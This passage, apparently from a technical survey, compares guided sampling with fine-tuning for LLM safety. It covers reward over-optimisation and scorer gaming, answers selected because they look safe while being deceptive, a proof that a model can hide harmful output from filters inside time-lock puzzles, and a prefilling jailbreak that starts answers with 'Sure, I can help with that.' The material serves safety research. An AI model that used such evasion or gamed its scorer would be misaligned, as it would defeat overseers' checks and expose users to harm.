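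A filter that can't redraw also has to withhold a minimum share of answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a fraction mu of answers is wrong and the target is a lower fraction alpha, this share is at least (mu − alpha)/(1 − alpha). For a model that is unsafe 30% of the time and a target of 1%, the minimum is 29%. Redrawing can reduce the share withheld by finding a safe answer to the same prompt.

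Kotte's experiments, on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions, also show how much exchangeability matters. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another where the model's error rate was above the target, the error rate among the released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

Some methods avoid the assumption by adjusting the threshold after each observed loss. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one that controls the long-run average loss without assumptions about the data. But the method can respond to a harmful answer only after someone has observed the harm. Adaptive conformal inference, a related method, did no better than a fixed threshold on Kotte's 16 transfers at any of the seven settings tried.

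### What testing and fine-tuning can promise

Testing works the same way for a guided sampler and a fine-tuned model. By the earlier limit of about 3/n for an event that never occurs in n independent draws, 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to 0.16%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million requests takes about three million tests without a failure. If InferenceGuard's perfect result covers all 3,400 test prompts for Beaver, its limit is about 0.09%, with failures judged by its own cost model.

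The limit applies only to prompts from the same source as the tests, and only to failures the graders detect. It also holds only if the developer chooses the system before testing it. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests on each of 20 versions that each fail an average of once in 1,000 requests. The chance that at least one version passes every test is 64%.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a separate test into fine-tuning. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

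1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Fine-tune for helpfulness, keeping the average cost plus a margin below the limit.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost over the test set.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The probability that the method returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is provably at most delta. The method can return such a model only if the bound in step 3 falls below the true average, which happens with probability at most delta. With 4,000 test answers, a standard deviation of 5 and delta at 10%, the bound is about 0.1 above the measured average. This calculation assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. For bounded costs, Hoeffding's inequality removes that assumption but gives a wider margin.

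The cautious training in step 2 makes a model more likely to pass the test, but the guarantee comes entirely from the test. A developer could therefore apply the same test to a guided sampler and get the same guarantee. That guarantee covers only the average cost and assumes that users' prompts follow the test distribution. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, which leaves its zero point arbitrary, so an average cost below zero doesn't by itself mean that the answers are safe.

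In 30 runs with delta set to 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model above the limit. Every candidate passed the test, so the runs didn't show whether the test would reject a model above the limit. With no failures in 30 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

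Fine-tuning has an advantage when a developer wants to show that a model is close to a graded target. The developer can calculate the exact probability that a fine-tuned model gives to an answer, so they can estimate the RLHF objective J(q) from samples. The identity that links J(q) to KL(q ‖ t) then gives the distance from the target, subject to the error in estimating log Z. With sequential Monte Carlo, the probability of returning an answer depends on all the particles and is usually impractical to calculate.

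Under a strict safe/unsafe condition, a fine-tuned model used alone has infinite KL(q ‖ t). But if the developer adds the same final check that a guided sampler uses, every released answer will have passed the scorer.

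## What happens when the safety scorer is wrong

A final check guarantees only that the scorer approved an answer. How often an approved answer is safe depends on the scorer's error rates and on how often the frozen model produces unsafe answers.

### When most approved answers are unsafe

Suppose a scorer misses 1% of unsafe answers and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. On a prompt where the frozen model is unsafe 30% of the time, 66.5% of draws are safe answers that pass and 0.3% are unsafe answers that pass. Rejection sampling then returns an unsafe answer 0.45% of the time. On a prompt where the model is unsafe 99.9% of the time, only 0.095% of draws are safe answers that pass and 1% are unsafe answers that pass, so 91% of the returned answers are unsafe.

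Approval by this scorer changes the odds that an answer is unsafe by the same factor on both prompts:

odds after approval = odds before × 0.01 / 0.95

Dividing the odds of an unsafe answer by 95 brings the unsafe rate below 1% for a prompt that starts at 3 to 7, but leaves it at about 91% for one that starts at 999 to 1. Getting the second prompt down to 1% would require a scorer that misses only about one unsafe answer in 100,000.

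The sampler here draws exactly from the frozen model conditioned on the scorer's approval, yet a program that always refused would be far safer. A more accurate sampler wouldn't help, because this one is already exact.

Limiting the number of draws helps. The table gives the results when the program returns a fixed refusal after reaching the limit.

| Maximum draws | 30% prompt: unsafe | 30% prompt: fixed refusal | 99.9% prompt: unsafe | 99.9% prompt: fixed refusal |
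|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 33.2% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.44% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 95.7% |
| 16 | 0.45% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 33.3% |
| No limit | 0.45% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% |

Stopping after four draws has almost no downside on the easier prompt and cuts unsafe output on the harder one from 91% to about 4%. If the scorer misses a fraction m of unsafe answers and the sampler makes at most n draws, the chance of releasing an unsafe answer is at most n × m, however bad the frozen model is.

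The limit works because a run of rejections is evidence about the prompt, and a program that keeps drawing doesn't use that evidence. If 1% of prompts are of the 99.9% kind and the rest are of the 30% kind, then 44% of prompts with four consecutive rejections are of the 99.9% kind. After ten rejections, nearly all of them are.

Attackers can write prompts that make the frozen model more likely to answer harmfully, or prompts that lead it to phrase harmful answers in ways the scorer misses. The limit protects against the first kind but not the second, which raises m above 1%. Attackers can also repeat a request. With four draws per request, 20 independent requests on the harder prompt have a 55% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer, so the program should also count rejections across a user's repeated requests.

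### Why more draws can make best-of-N worse

With graded scores, a sampler that searches for high scores also finds answers that the scorer overrates. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues work out how much true quality this must cost. Let r(y) be the scorer's reward and u(y) the true reward, which nobody observes. They define the scorer's error on a prompt, epsilon, by

epsilon² = average under p of (r(y) − u(y))²

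Epsilon can be small even if the scorer is badly wrong about answers that the frozen model rarely gives. Suppose the scorer is a full point too high on one answer in 10,000 and exact on the rest. Epsilon is only 0.01, but a sampler that returns nothing except those overrated answers loses the full point. For any distribution q, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average under q of |r(y) − u(y)| ≤ √(C × epsilon²)

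where C is the average of q(y)/p(y) under q, a milder form of answer-level coverage. In this example C is 10,000 and the bound is exactly 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that no sampling method can avoid such losses in general. For any method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of some distribution with coverage at most C by at least a quarter of √(C × epsilon²). If epsilon is 0.01, this shortfall is at least 0.025 when C is 100 and 0.25 when C is 10,000. This is a worst case, and a particular scorer may do much better. But on the 99.9% prompt above, epsilon² is about 0.01 and C is 1,000 for the truly safe target, so the square root is about 3.2. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the scorer's average accuracy guarantees nothing on that prompt.

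For best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N draws, they prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/epsilon) / N + √(N × epsilon²)

where R is the largest possible reward and N is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1, and every other answer deserves and gets 0.5. Best-of-4 returns a worthless answer 0.4% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

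Even with the best N, the shortfall of best-of-N can be of order epsilon^(2/3), whereas the general limit is of order epsilon. If epsilon is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. When answer-level coverage is no larger than C, as it is for a safe/unsafe condition, a well-chosen N brings the shortfall close to the general limit. But the right N varies by prompt, and a developer has no direct way to find the point at which more draws start to do harm.

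### A pessimistic sampler

Huang and colleagues also propose a sampler, InferenceTimePessimism, whose guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. It replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a chi-square penalty, which rises much faster when q gives an answer many times its frozen-model probability. The optimum is

q(y) = p(y) × max(0, (r(y) − theta)/beta)

where theta is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The tilt is now a straight line in the reward instead of an exponential, and answers that score below theta get no probability at all. The sampler approximates this distribution in four steps:

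1. Draw N answers from the frozen model and score them.
2. Find the theta at which the tilt averages 1 over those answers.
3. Go through N draws and accept each with probability proportional to its tilt, returning the first one accepted.
4. If no draw succeeds, return one more answer from the frozen model.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and a beta of 0.1, the linear tilt multiplies an answer's probability by at most 11. The exponential tilt can multiply the odds between two answers by 22,000. In the example with one worthless answer in 1,000, the exponential tilt raises its share of the output from 0.1% to 13%, and the linear tilt raises it to 0.6%. (The two penalties aren't on the same scale, so an equal beta doesn't mean equal steering.)

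For large enough N, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C × epsilon²) + beta × C + epsilon²/beta

Setting beta to epsilon/√C makes the three terms equal, and their total matches the general limit apart from a constant. Drawing more samples can't take the result past this bound. Huang and colleagues note that no choice of beta gives the exponential tilt the same guarantee. But the developer doesn't know C or epsilon, so in practice beta has to be tuned.

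This kind of pessimism discounts high scores and keeps sampling close to the frozen model, which doesn't help if the frozen model is itself unsafe. On the 99.9% prompt, with a pass-or-fail reward and beta at 0.1, the linear tilt puts 88% of its probability on answers that failed the check, and 99% of its output is unsafe. A developer who uses the method for safety should therefore keep the final check and the fixed refusal.

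The experiments used mathematics and chemistry questions, with about 20,000 answers per question scored by four reward models. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with the unguided Mistral-7B model on GSM8K's school problems and the harder MATH set, with a budget of 8,192 draws.

| Scorer | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
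| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +4.2% | −12.1% | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +25.4% | +22.5% | +46.2% | +47.5% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +57.3% | +58.3% | +129.6% | +133.1% |
| ArmoRM (about 8 billion) | +53.2% | +63.7% | +91.4% | +102.1% |

Best-of-N with the weakest scorer made the model worse than no guidance at all. Pessimism prevented this, but it reduced the gain when the scorer was strongest. Huang and colleagues examined one question in detail and found that ArmoRM scored the best correct answers above every incorrect one, so best-of-N had no overrated incorrect answers to pick. The comparison also favours pessimism, because they tuned its beta but fixed N for best-of-N. When they tuned N too, the methods performed about equally well. They attribute this to the pass-or-fail grading, under which the two measures of coverage coincide. None of the tasks tested for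 harmful answers.

### Over-optimisation in sampling and training

Researchers call this decline over-optimisation, and it also affects fine-tuning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in the classic paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons that this larger model had labelled. Then they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

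In both cases it rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted were

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

with separate values of a and b for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it with N up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline, while below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

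Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but later reached a higher gold peak. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. The models were small and old, and the gold reward measured general quality, so the higher peak is weak evidence that fine-tuning is safer.

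Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers that score x points above average then yields, on average,

true gain = x × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If a third of the variance in proxy reward is noise, an extra 3 points of proxy reward bring 2 points of true reward. The noise makes the gain smaller but never turns it into a loss. So the proxies' errors must have been larger, or of a different kind, among the highest-scoring answers.

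Recent work tries to make samplers more robust to scorer errors. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) intervene only where the model is uncertain about the next token, inserting a few tokens chosen with the reward model's gradients. They report better results on safety, helpfulness and reasoning benchmarks and less exploitation of the scorer. But their guidance still comes from a reward model, so it presumably inherits that model's confident mistakes.

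Wang and colleagues combined several language models and reward models and calibrated the weight of each, which made sampling more robust without reducing its benefits. How much combining scorers can help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If two scorers each have the error rates of the main example and err independently, requiring both to approve lowers unsafe output on the 99.9% prompt from 91% to 10%. If they miss the same answers, the second adds nothing. Scorers trained on similar data are likely to fall in between.

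### Selecting for the appearance of safety

Conditioning on approval also changes which explanation of an answer is most likely. *Interactions with other approaches*, part of a 2023 series by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues on conditioning predictive models, considers a model fine-tuned to be helpful. Its behaviour might equally match the condition "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both conditions predict text that earns a high reward, so the reward doesn't show which one the model matches. Similarly, a reward for images that people find beautiful might select for beauty or for someone who wants the rater's approval.

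Conditioning on the scorer's approval removes careless harm, but it doesn't remove harm that looks safe and can make deceptive answers a larger share of the output. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. Suppose 99% of the frozen model's answers read as if an honest author wrote them and 1% as if a deceptive author did. The scorer approves 95% of the honest answers and 99.9% of the deceptive ones. Conditioning on one approval raises the deceptive share only from 1% to 1.05%. If the same author writes all 20 answers in a conversation and the scorer approves every one, the probability that the author is deceptive rises to 2.7%.

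Conditioning can't create deception the frozen model didn't already produce, but it can multiply the share of any kind of answer by up to 1/Z, where Z is the chance of approval. When approval is common, the effect is small. When Z is about 0.011, as on the 99.9% prompt, answers that are unsafe but look safe can go from 1% of draws to 91% of the output.

Critics may also doubt that a language model's text has anything like a hidden author. Hubinger and colleagues treat the claim that RLHF produces a conditioned predictor as an open hypothesis. This doubt matters less for a guided sampler, which conditions the frozen model by design. The author's motives make no difference if the scorer judges a single answer correctly and the conversation ends there, but they matter if it continues, because the model then extends the approved text with whatever it predicts is most likely to follow.

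Hubinger and colleagues suggest limiting the strength of the update with a KL penalty or a bounded reward, preferably the log of a person's estimated probability that the answer has the desired property. With beta at 1 and rewards between −3 and 0, for example, the relative odds of any two explanations can change by at most a factor of about 20. This also limits how far the sampler can suppress real harm. A scorer that checks facts or runs code avoids that trade-off, because a deceptive answer can't easily fake the result.

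### Harm that no efficient filter can find

Some harms may be undetectable by any practical scorer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves results of this kind for filters that see only a model's prompts and answers. The result most relevant to sampling, which concerns answers, is that for every language model there is a second model, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful under some definition of harm, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs, even if the filter uses more computation than the model.

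The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even if many computers work in parallel. The second model hides such a puzzle in the random choices used to generate ordinary-looking text. A filter that can't solve the puzzle can't distinguish this text from harmless text, so it must accept both or reject both.

A companion result covers prompts: for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can recognise every prompt that leads to harm. If the model secretly cooperates with a malicious user, even slower filters fail. Those versions need weaker assumptions, namely that public-key encryption exists or that one-way functions do. (A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.)

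Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model for the main prompt result is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. They also note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. In the output result, harm depends on a puzzle that would take exponential time to solve, so neither a filter nor a user could extract hidden instructions. The result is better read as a model of answers whose harm appears only when someone acts on them. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

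The results leave several defences open. The theorems don't cover a filter that can access the model's weights or internal activations, or a developer who knows how the frozen model was made and has good reason to think it isn't malicious. A fixed refusal is still safe, because the construction needs text that could be worded in many ways to hide a message.

### Whether new attacks on cryptography change this

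The main construction uses a time-lock puzzle based on RSA numbers, which are products of two large primes. Solving it takes a long chain of squarings that nobody knows how to shorten without the primes. Other time-lock puzzles are based on a version of Learning With Errors, a problem from lattice cryptography that researchers believe is hard even for quantum computers.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say these weaknesses don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards. According to an Axios report that interstice (2026) reposted in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that work leads to a fast way to factor RSA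 numbers, the RSA puzzle fails, because anyone with the primes can take the shortcut.

The lattice route has also come under pressure. Ben-Sasson writes in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) that a new algorithm from Anthropic could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to resist quantum computers, though these may not include the version of Learning With Errors that time-lock puzzles use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported better attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on a shortened form of the AES cipher. Neither source shows that one-way functions don't exist.

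These advances make the assumptions less certain but don't refute the theorems. Goldwasser, who also co-wrote the paper on filters, argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Breaking an assumption would remove one proof that good filters are impossible, but it wouldn't supply a good filter. One result for cooperating models doesn't depend on these assumptions. If the model and a user share a long enough random secret, they can disguise a single harmful prompt perfectly.

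### Whether fine-tuning averages the errors out

Fine-tuning has these problems too, because developers train models with the same imperfect scorers. On the 99.9% prompt, with pass or fail as the reward and beta at 0.1, the exact RLHF optimum also produces unsafe responses 91% of the time. But real training may not reach that optimum, which in this case can make the model safer.

If the scorer's mistakes follow no pattern that the model can learn, training responds only to the average score of each kind of answer, which is 0.95 for safe answers and 0.01 for unsafe ones. The best model under that restriction is unsafe 7.6% of the time. It can't single out the unsafe answers that happen to pass, whereas rejection sampling does because it checks each draw. A sampler could get the same benefit as training by exponentiating the average predicted reward, the rule that earlier looked like an error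 in controlled decoding. Both approaches require first finding enough safe answers to such prompts to learn from.

The result reverses if the mistakes follow a pattern. If the 1% of unsafe answers that pass are all in Welsh, a model can learn to answer in Welsh, and the optimum gives an unsafe answer to this prompt about 94% of the time. The model may also start using Welsh on prompts where the frozen model rarely would have, and the habit stays in the weights after the developer corrects the scorer.

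The evidence suggests that much of the error comes from training. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward eventually fell under reinforcement learning too, which independent noise alone would not cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that fine-tune directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve above fitted the results well, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for answer length, a feature that smaller models exploited more, did not prevent the decline. The Alpaca-7B results described earlier suggest the same for safety, since the cost model that guided the training approved far more of the answers than GPT-4 did.

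A scorer used for the final check may miss 1% of the frozen model's unsafe answers but a larger share of those from a model fine-tuned to satisfy the same scorer, since that model may have learned to produce answers the scorer misses. A developer who combines fine-tuning with a filter should therefore use a separately trained scorer for the filter and measure its errors on the fine-tuned model's answers.

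## Measured results against fine-tuned models

The theory explains how guided sampling could match fine-tuning, but only experiments can show whether it does. Few experiments compare the two directly.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should start from the same model, preferably one without safety training, for the reason given earlier. They should also use the same scorer, or one may win only because its scorer is better. A different judge has to grade the answers, because both methods tend to find answers that the shared scorer overrates. The Alpaca-7B experiment described earlier showed how large this effect can be.

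A comparison should measure helpfulness as carefully as harm, because a model can score as perfectly safe by refusing every request. If one method is safer and the other more helpful, one safety score and one helpfulness score for each aren't enough to show which is better. The developer has to vary the strength of both methods and compare their helpfulness at equal safety, spending the same effort on tuning each. The comparison should also report each method's compute, because a sampler may need to generate dozens of answers to match one answer from a fine-tuned model.

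Small differences on small test sets could easily be due to chance. For two methods that each fail on about 10% of 1,024 prompts, that includes any gap of less than about 2.6 percentage points.

### Calibrating best-of-N for a cost cap

Chittepu and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), finds the multiplier lambda for a cap on average cost and gives a sampler the combined score r − lambda c. Calibration works as follows:

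1. Draw 20 answers from the frozen model for each of 2,000 prompts, and score each answer for reward and cost.
2. For a trial lambda, weight each stored answer by exp((r − lambda c)/beta) and compute the weighted average cost.
3. Adjust lambda by binary search until that average equals the cap.
4. Repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data, and use the 97.5th percentile of the results as a cautious choice of lambda.

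The resampling takes about two minutes because it reuses the stored scores. The main sampler is then best-of-20 with the combined score.

A theorem limits the error in the estimated lambda. Suppose rewards lie between −R and R, costs lie between −C and C, and the search covers lambda from 0 to L. With n prompts and k answers per prompt, the estimate is within epsilon/mu of the best lambda with probability at least 1 − delta, where mu is the smallest curvature of the dual function g on that range and

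epsilon = 2C × √(2 log(2(n + 1)/delta) / n) + C² L/(beta × n) + (C/√k) × (rho + rho²/2)

rho = exp(2(R + L × C)/beta)

The result applies only if epsilon/mu is smaller than the distance from the best lambda to either end of the search range.

The last term of epsilon, which comes from having only k answers per prompt, makes the bound very loose. If R, C, L and beta are all 1, the term is about 345 with 20 answers per prompt, and the theorem's condition fails. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 240 million answers per prompt, and adding prompts doesn't reduce it. The theorem also concerns the lambda for the exponential tilt, but best-of-N produces a different distribution.

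The measurements give better evidence that the calibration works. The table shows the average cost of best-of-20 answers from Llama-3.2-3B under several caps.

| Cap on average cost | Calibrated lambda | Average cost of best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None found | |

The sampler met every cap for which calibration found a lambda. Near a cost of −4.5, even a slight reduction requires a very large penalty, because an unlimited penalty can only select the lowest-cost of the 20 answers drawn for each prompt. Drawing more answers might therefore meet the −5 cap.

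### Results against Safe RLHF and SafeDPO

For the comparison with fine-tuning, Chittepu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B to follow instructions, using the public Alpaca dataset. Every method started from these two models. The researchers trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared answers separately for helpfulness and harm.

The fine-tuned methods in the comparison included Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning under the same cost cap, and SafeDPO, which trains directly on preference data adjusted for safety. SafeDPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely without reinforcement learning. Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own version of SafeDPO because no public code existed.

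The cap was lower for Llama (−4) than for Qwen (0.8) because the Llama model already had a low average cost. The cost models learned only from comparisons, so neither cap corresponds to an absolute level of safety.

In the Llama test, two larger models with 7 billion parameters each judged the answers to 1,024 prompts, one for helpfulness and the other for harm. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between the two. Best-of-20 with the calibrated lambda was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. With lambda at zero, its answers were very harmful. Raising lambda from 0.6 to 2.0 made them less helpful and only slightly safer.

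Best-of-20 may have lost to Safe RLHF partly because it can't move far from the frozen model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most 2.05 nats by the earlier bound, which doesn't apply to fine-tuning. Chittepu and colleagues didn't test whether more draws would close the gap.

Samplers that steered token by token did worse. All three were more harmless than the starting model but less helpful. CD-Q, which predicts the average final reward, did better than ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, and PARGS, a method by Rashid and colleagues that trains a reward model on partial answers. This ranking fits the earlier argument that a sampler needs to estimate how an answer will end. But all three used one fixed steering strength, so a gentler setting might have preserved more helpfulness.

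The experiment has other gaps. Chittepu and colleagues list the hardware for each training run but not how long it took, so readers can't compare total compute. They repeated the comparison for Qwen with only 256 prompts, which makes those averages about half as precise. They also calibrated lambda for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and met the cap again, but didn't compare that model with a fine-tuned one.

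### Why the judges disagreed

GPT-4o-mini also rated the Llama answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Safe RLHF again ranked first, and best-of-20 was comparable to SafeDPO. But the ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with lambda, even though the scores from the 7-billion-parameter judges had varied widely with it.

To explain this, Chittepu and colleagues calculated the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings across all methods and values of lambda. It was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the specialised judges. GPT-4o-mini seems to have rated overall quality twice instead of rating helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Raising lambda trades some helpfulness for safety, so the scores from a judge that merges the two may change little. Chittepu and colleagues therefore recommend the specialised judges for measuring this trade-off.

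Their explanation is plausible, but the correlations don't show which judge is more accurate, since two nearly independent sets of scores can both be wrong. The specialised judges also come from the research group that produced BeaverTails, so they may share some errors with the scorers that guided the sampler. A larger lambda might then improve the scores from both without making the answers noticeably safer, which would also explain GPT-4o-mini's flat ratings. People would have to rate the answers to settle this. Safe RLHF's lead is more reliable because it appears in the scores from both kinds of judge.

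### Distance from a shared target

Another way to compare the methods is to measure how closely each approximates the same target distribution t. This needs no outside judge, but it shows only how well a method satisfies the scorer that defines the target. Zhao and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024, using the small models described above.

The earlier results from that test compared ways of learning a look-ahead function, but the test also included two fine-tuning methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, trains the model's distribution q to minimise KL(q ‖ t). Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(t ‖ q) instead. Each cell in the table gives KL(q ‖ t) followed by KL(t ‖ q), in nats.

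| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Leading into given text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (fine-tuning) | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| DPG (fine-tuning) | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Contrastive look-ahead | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning look-ahead | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO look-ahead | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
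| Classification look-ahead (FUDGE) | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |

On toxic stories, the best method depended on the direction of the KL divergence. PPO had the lowest KL(q ‖ t), the quantity it minimises, which is large when a method produces answers that are rare under the target. Contrastive learning, which is designed to cover the whole target, had the lowest KL(t ‖ q), which is large when a method misses answers that are common under the target. DPG was close behind on that measure. On the reviews, contrastive learning did best in both directions.

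DPG did best by both measures on the third task, where exact examples are easy to make. The frozen model writes 25 tokens, and the program treats the last 10 as given and the first 15 as a correct answer. DPG can learn directly from these examples. Contrastive learning uses them too, but it also needs samples from its own current approximation, which the program can only estimate. PPO learns only from its own attempts, which may explain why it missed so much of the target.

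Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may work better when exact samples are available, and contrastive learning when the developer has to reweight imperfect ones. The type of training data and the loss function therefore mattered at least as much as whether a method changed the model's weights.

None of the methods was very accurate. A KL(t ‖ q) of 1.07 nats means that the sampler gives answers drawn from the target about a third of the probability the target does, on a geometric average. For DPG on the third task, the fraction is about 1/134.

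The samplers here generated one answer per request. Resampling among several partial answers could reduce their error, but it could do the same for a fine-tuned model used as the proposal.

### Reward for a given distance from the frozen model

In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues compared controlled decoding with fine-tuning by PPO, DPO and IPO (a DPO variant). They varied the strength of each method and plotted average reward against KL divergence from the frozen model. For DPO and IPO, the preference data came from new answers by the model being trained. The tasks were writing longer replies, scoring well on a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and writing better summaries.

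The paper tested both token-by-token steering and a blockwise method that draws several short continuations, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats. The blockwise method reached about the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates.

The bounds on KL divergence may explain this. Choosing the best of 4 whole answers allows a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. Choosing the best of 4 candidates for each of four blocks raises the limit to 2.5 nats, about the same as for best-of-34, without generating more tokens. The blockwise sampler can therefore move further from the frozen model, but it depends on accurate predictions from unfinished answers.

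These comparisons are hard to interpret as evidence about safety. A reward model measured the gains, and only one of the three tasks involved harm. Mudgal and colleagues plotted an upper bound on the KL divergence for best-of-N and blockwise sampling, so these methods may look further from the frozen model than they were. They acknowledge that measuring divergence over complete answers also favors methods trained to balance reward against that divergence. The results of Gao and colleagues are further evidence against using KL divergence as a common scale for comparing methods.

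### Steering models with less safety training

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) steered three Llama models that had received only supervised fine-tuning. It also tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released chat model with further safety training. The prompts were the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark, and a separate classifier judged the answers.

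Yuan and colleagues' method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), starts with complete answers and treats the model's token scores as continuous numbers. It repeatedly adjusts those scores along the gradient of the log target probability and adds random noise. It then turns the result back into text. With enough steps, SEA should approach the RLHF target, but Yuan and colleagues stop it early to save time.

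| Llama model | Unguided: harmful | Best-of-64: harmful | SEA: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, supervised only | 66.0% | 43.9% | 5.6% |
| 3B, supervised only | 50.8% | 28.3% | 6.9% |
| 8B, supervised only | 14.4% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| 1B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The unguided Instruct model was safer than any of the other three with guidance. It gave 4 harmful answers, compared with 29 from the 1B supervised model with SEA and 20 from the 8B one. The Instruct model had different training data and more training overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

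Increasing the number of draws from 32 to 64 barely changed the best-of-N results. The remaining failures must come from prompts on which 64 draws almost never include a safe answer, from the reward model scoring an unsafe answer above a safe one, or from both. These two problems need different solutions, and the harmful rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

SEA's low harmful rates also call for caution. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reward from SEA, it still lowered the 1B model's harmful rate from 66.0% to 19.6%. They attribute this to a wider search, but it means much of the improvement didn't depend on the reward. Lin and Zhang later tested SEA on other models and found that it often produced incoherent text, which can lower a harmful rate without making the answers safe. On an 8B model, SEA's answers scored 7.34 for helpfulness, compared with 8.03 for unguided answers.

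### Attacks that begin the answer

In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer. Lin and Zhang added "Sure, I can help with that." to harmful requests and let the model continue. The sampler therefore can't choose between opening with "Sure" and "Sorry", as it could in the earlier example.

Their gradient-based method from the previous section, Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO), works on one segment of the answer at a time:

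1. The model writes until its uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, exceeds a threshold.
2. The program uses the reward model's gradient to choose a new first token for the segment, and the model rewrites the segment from there.
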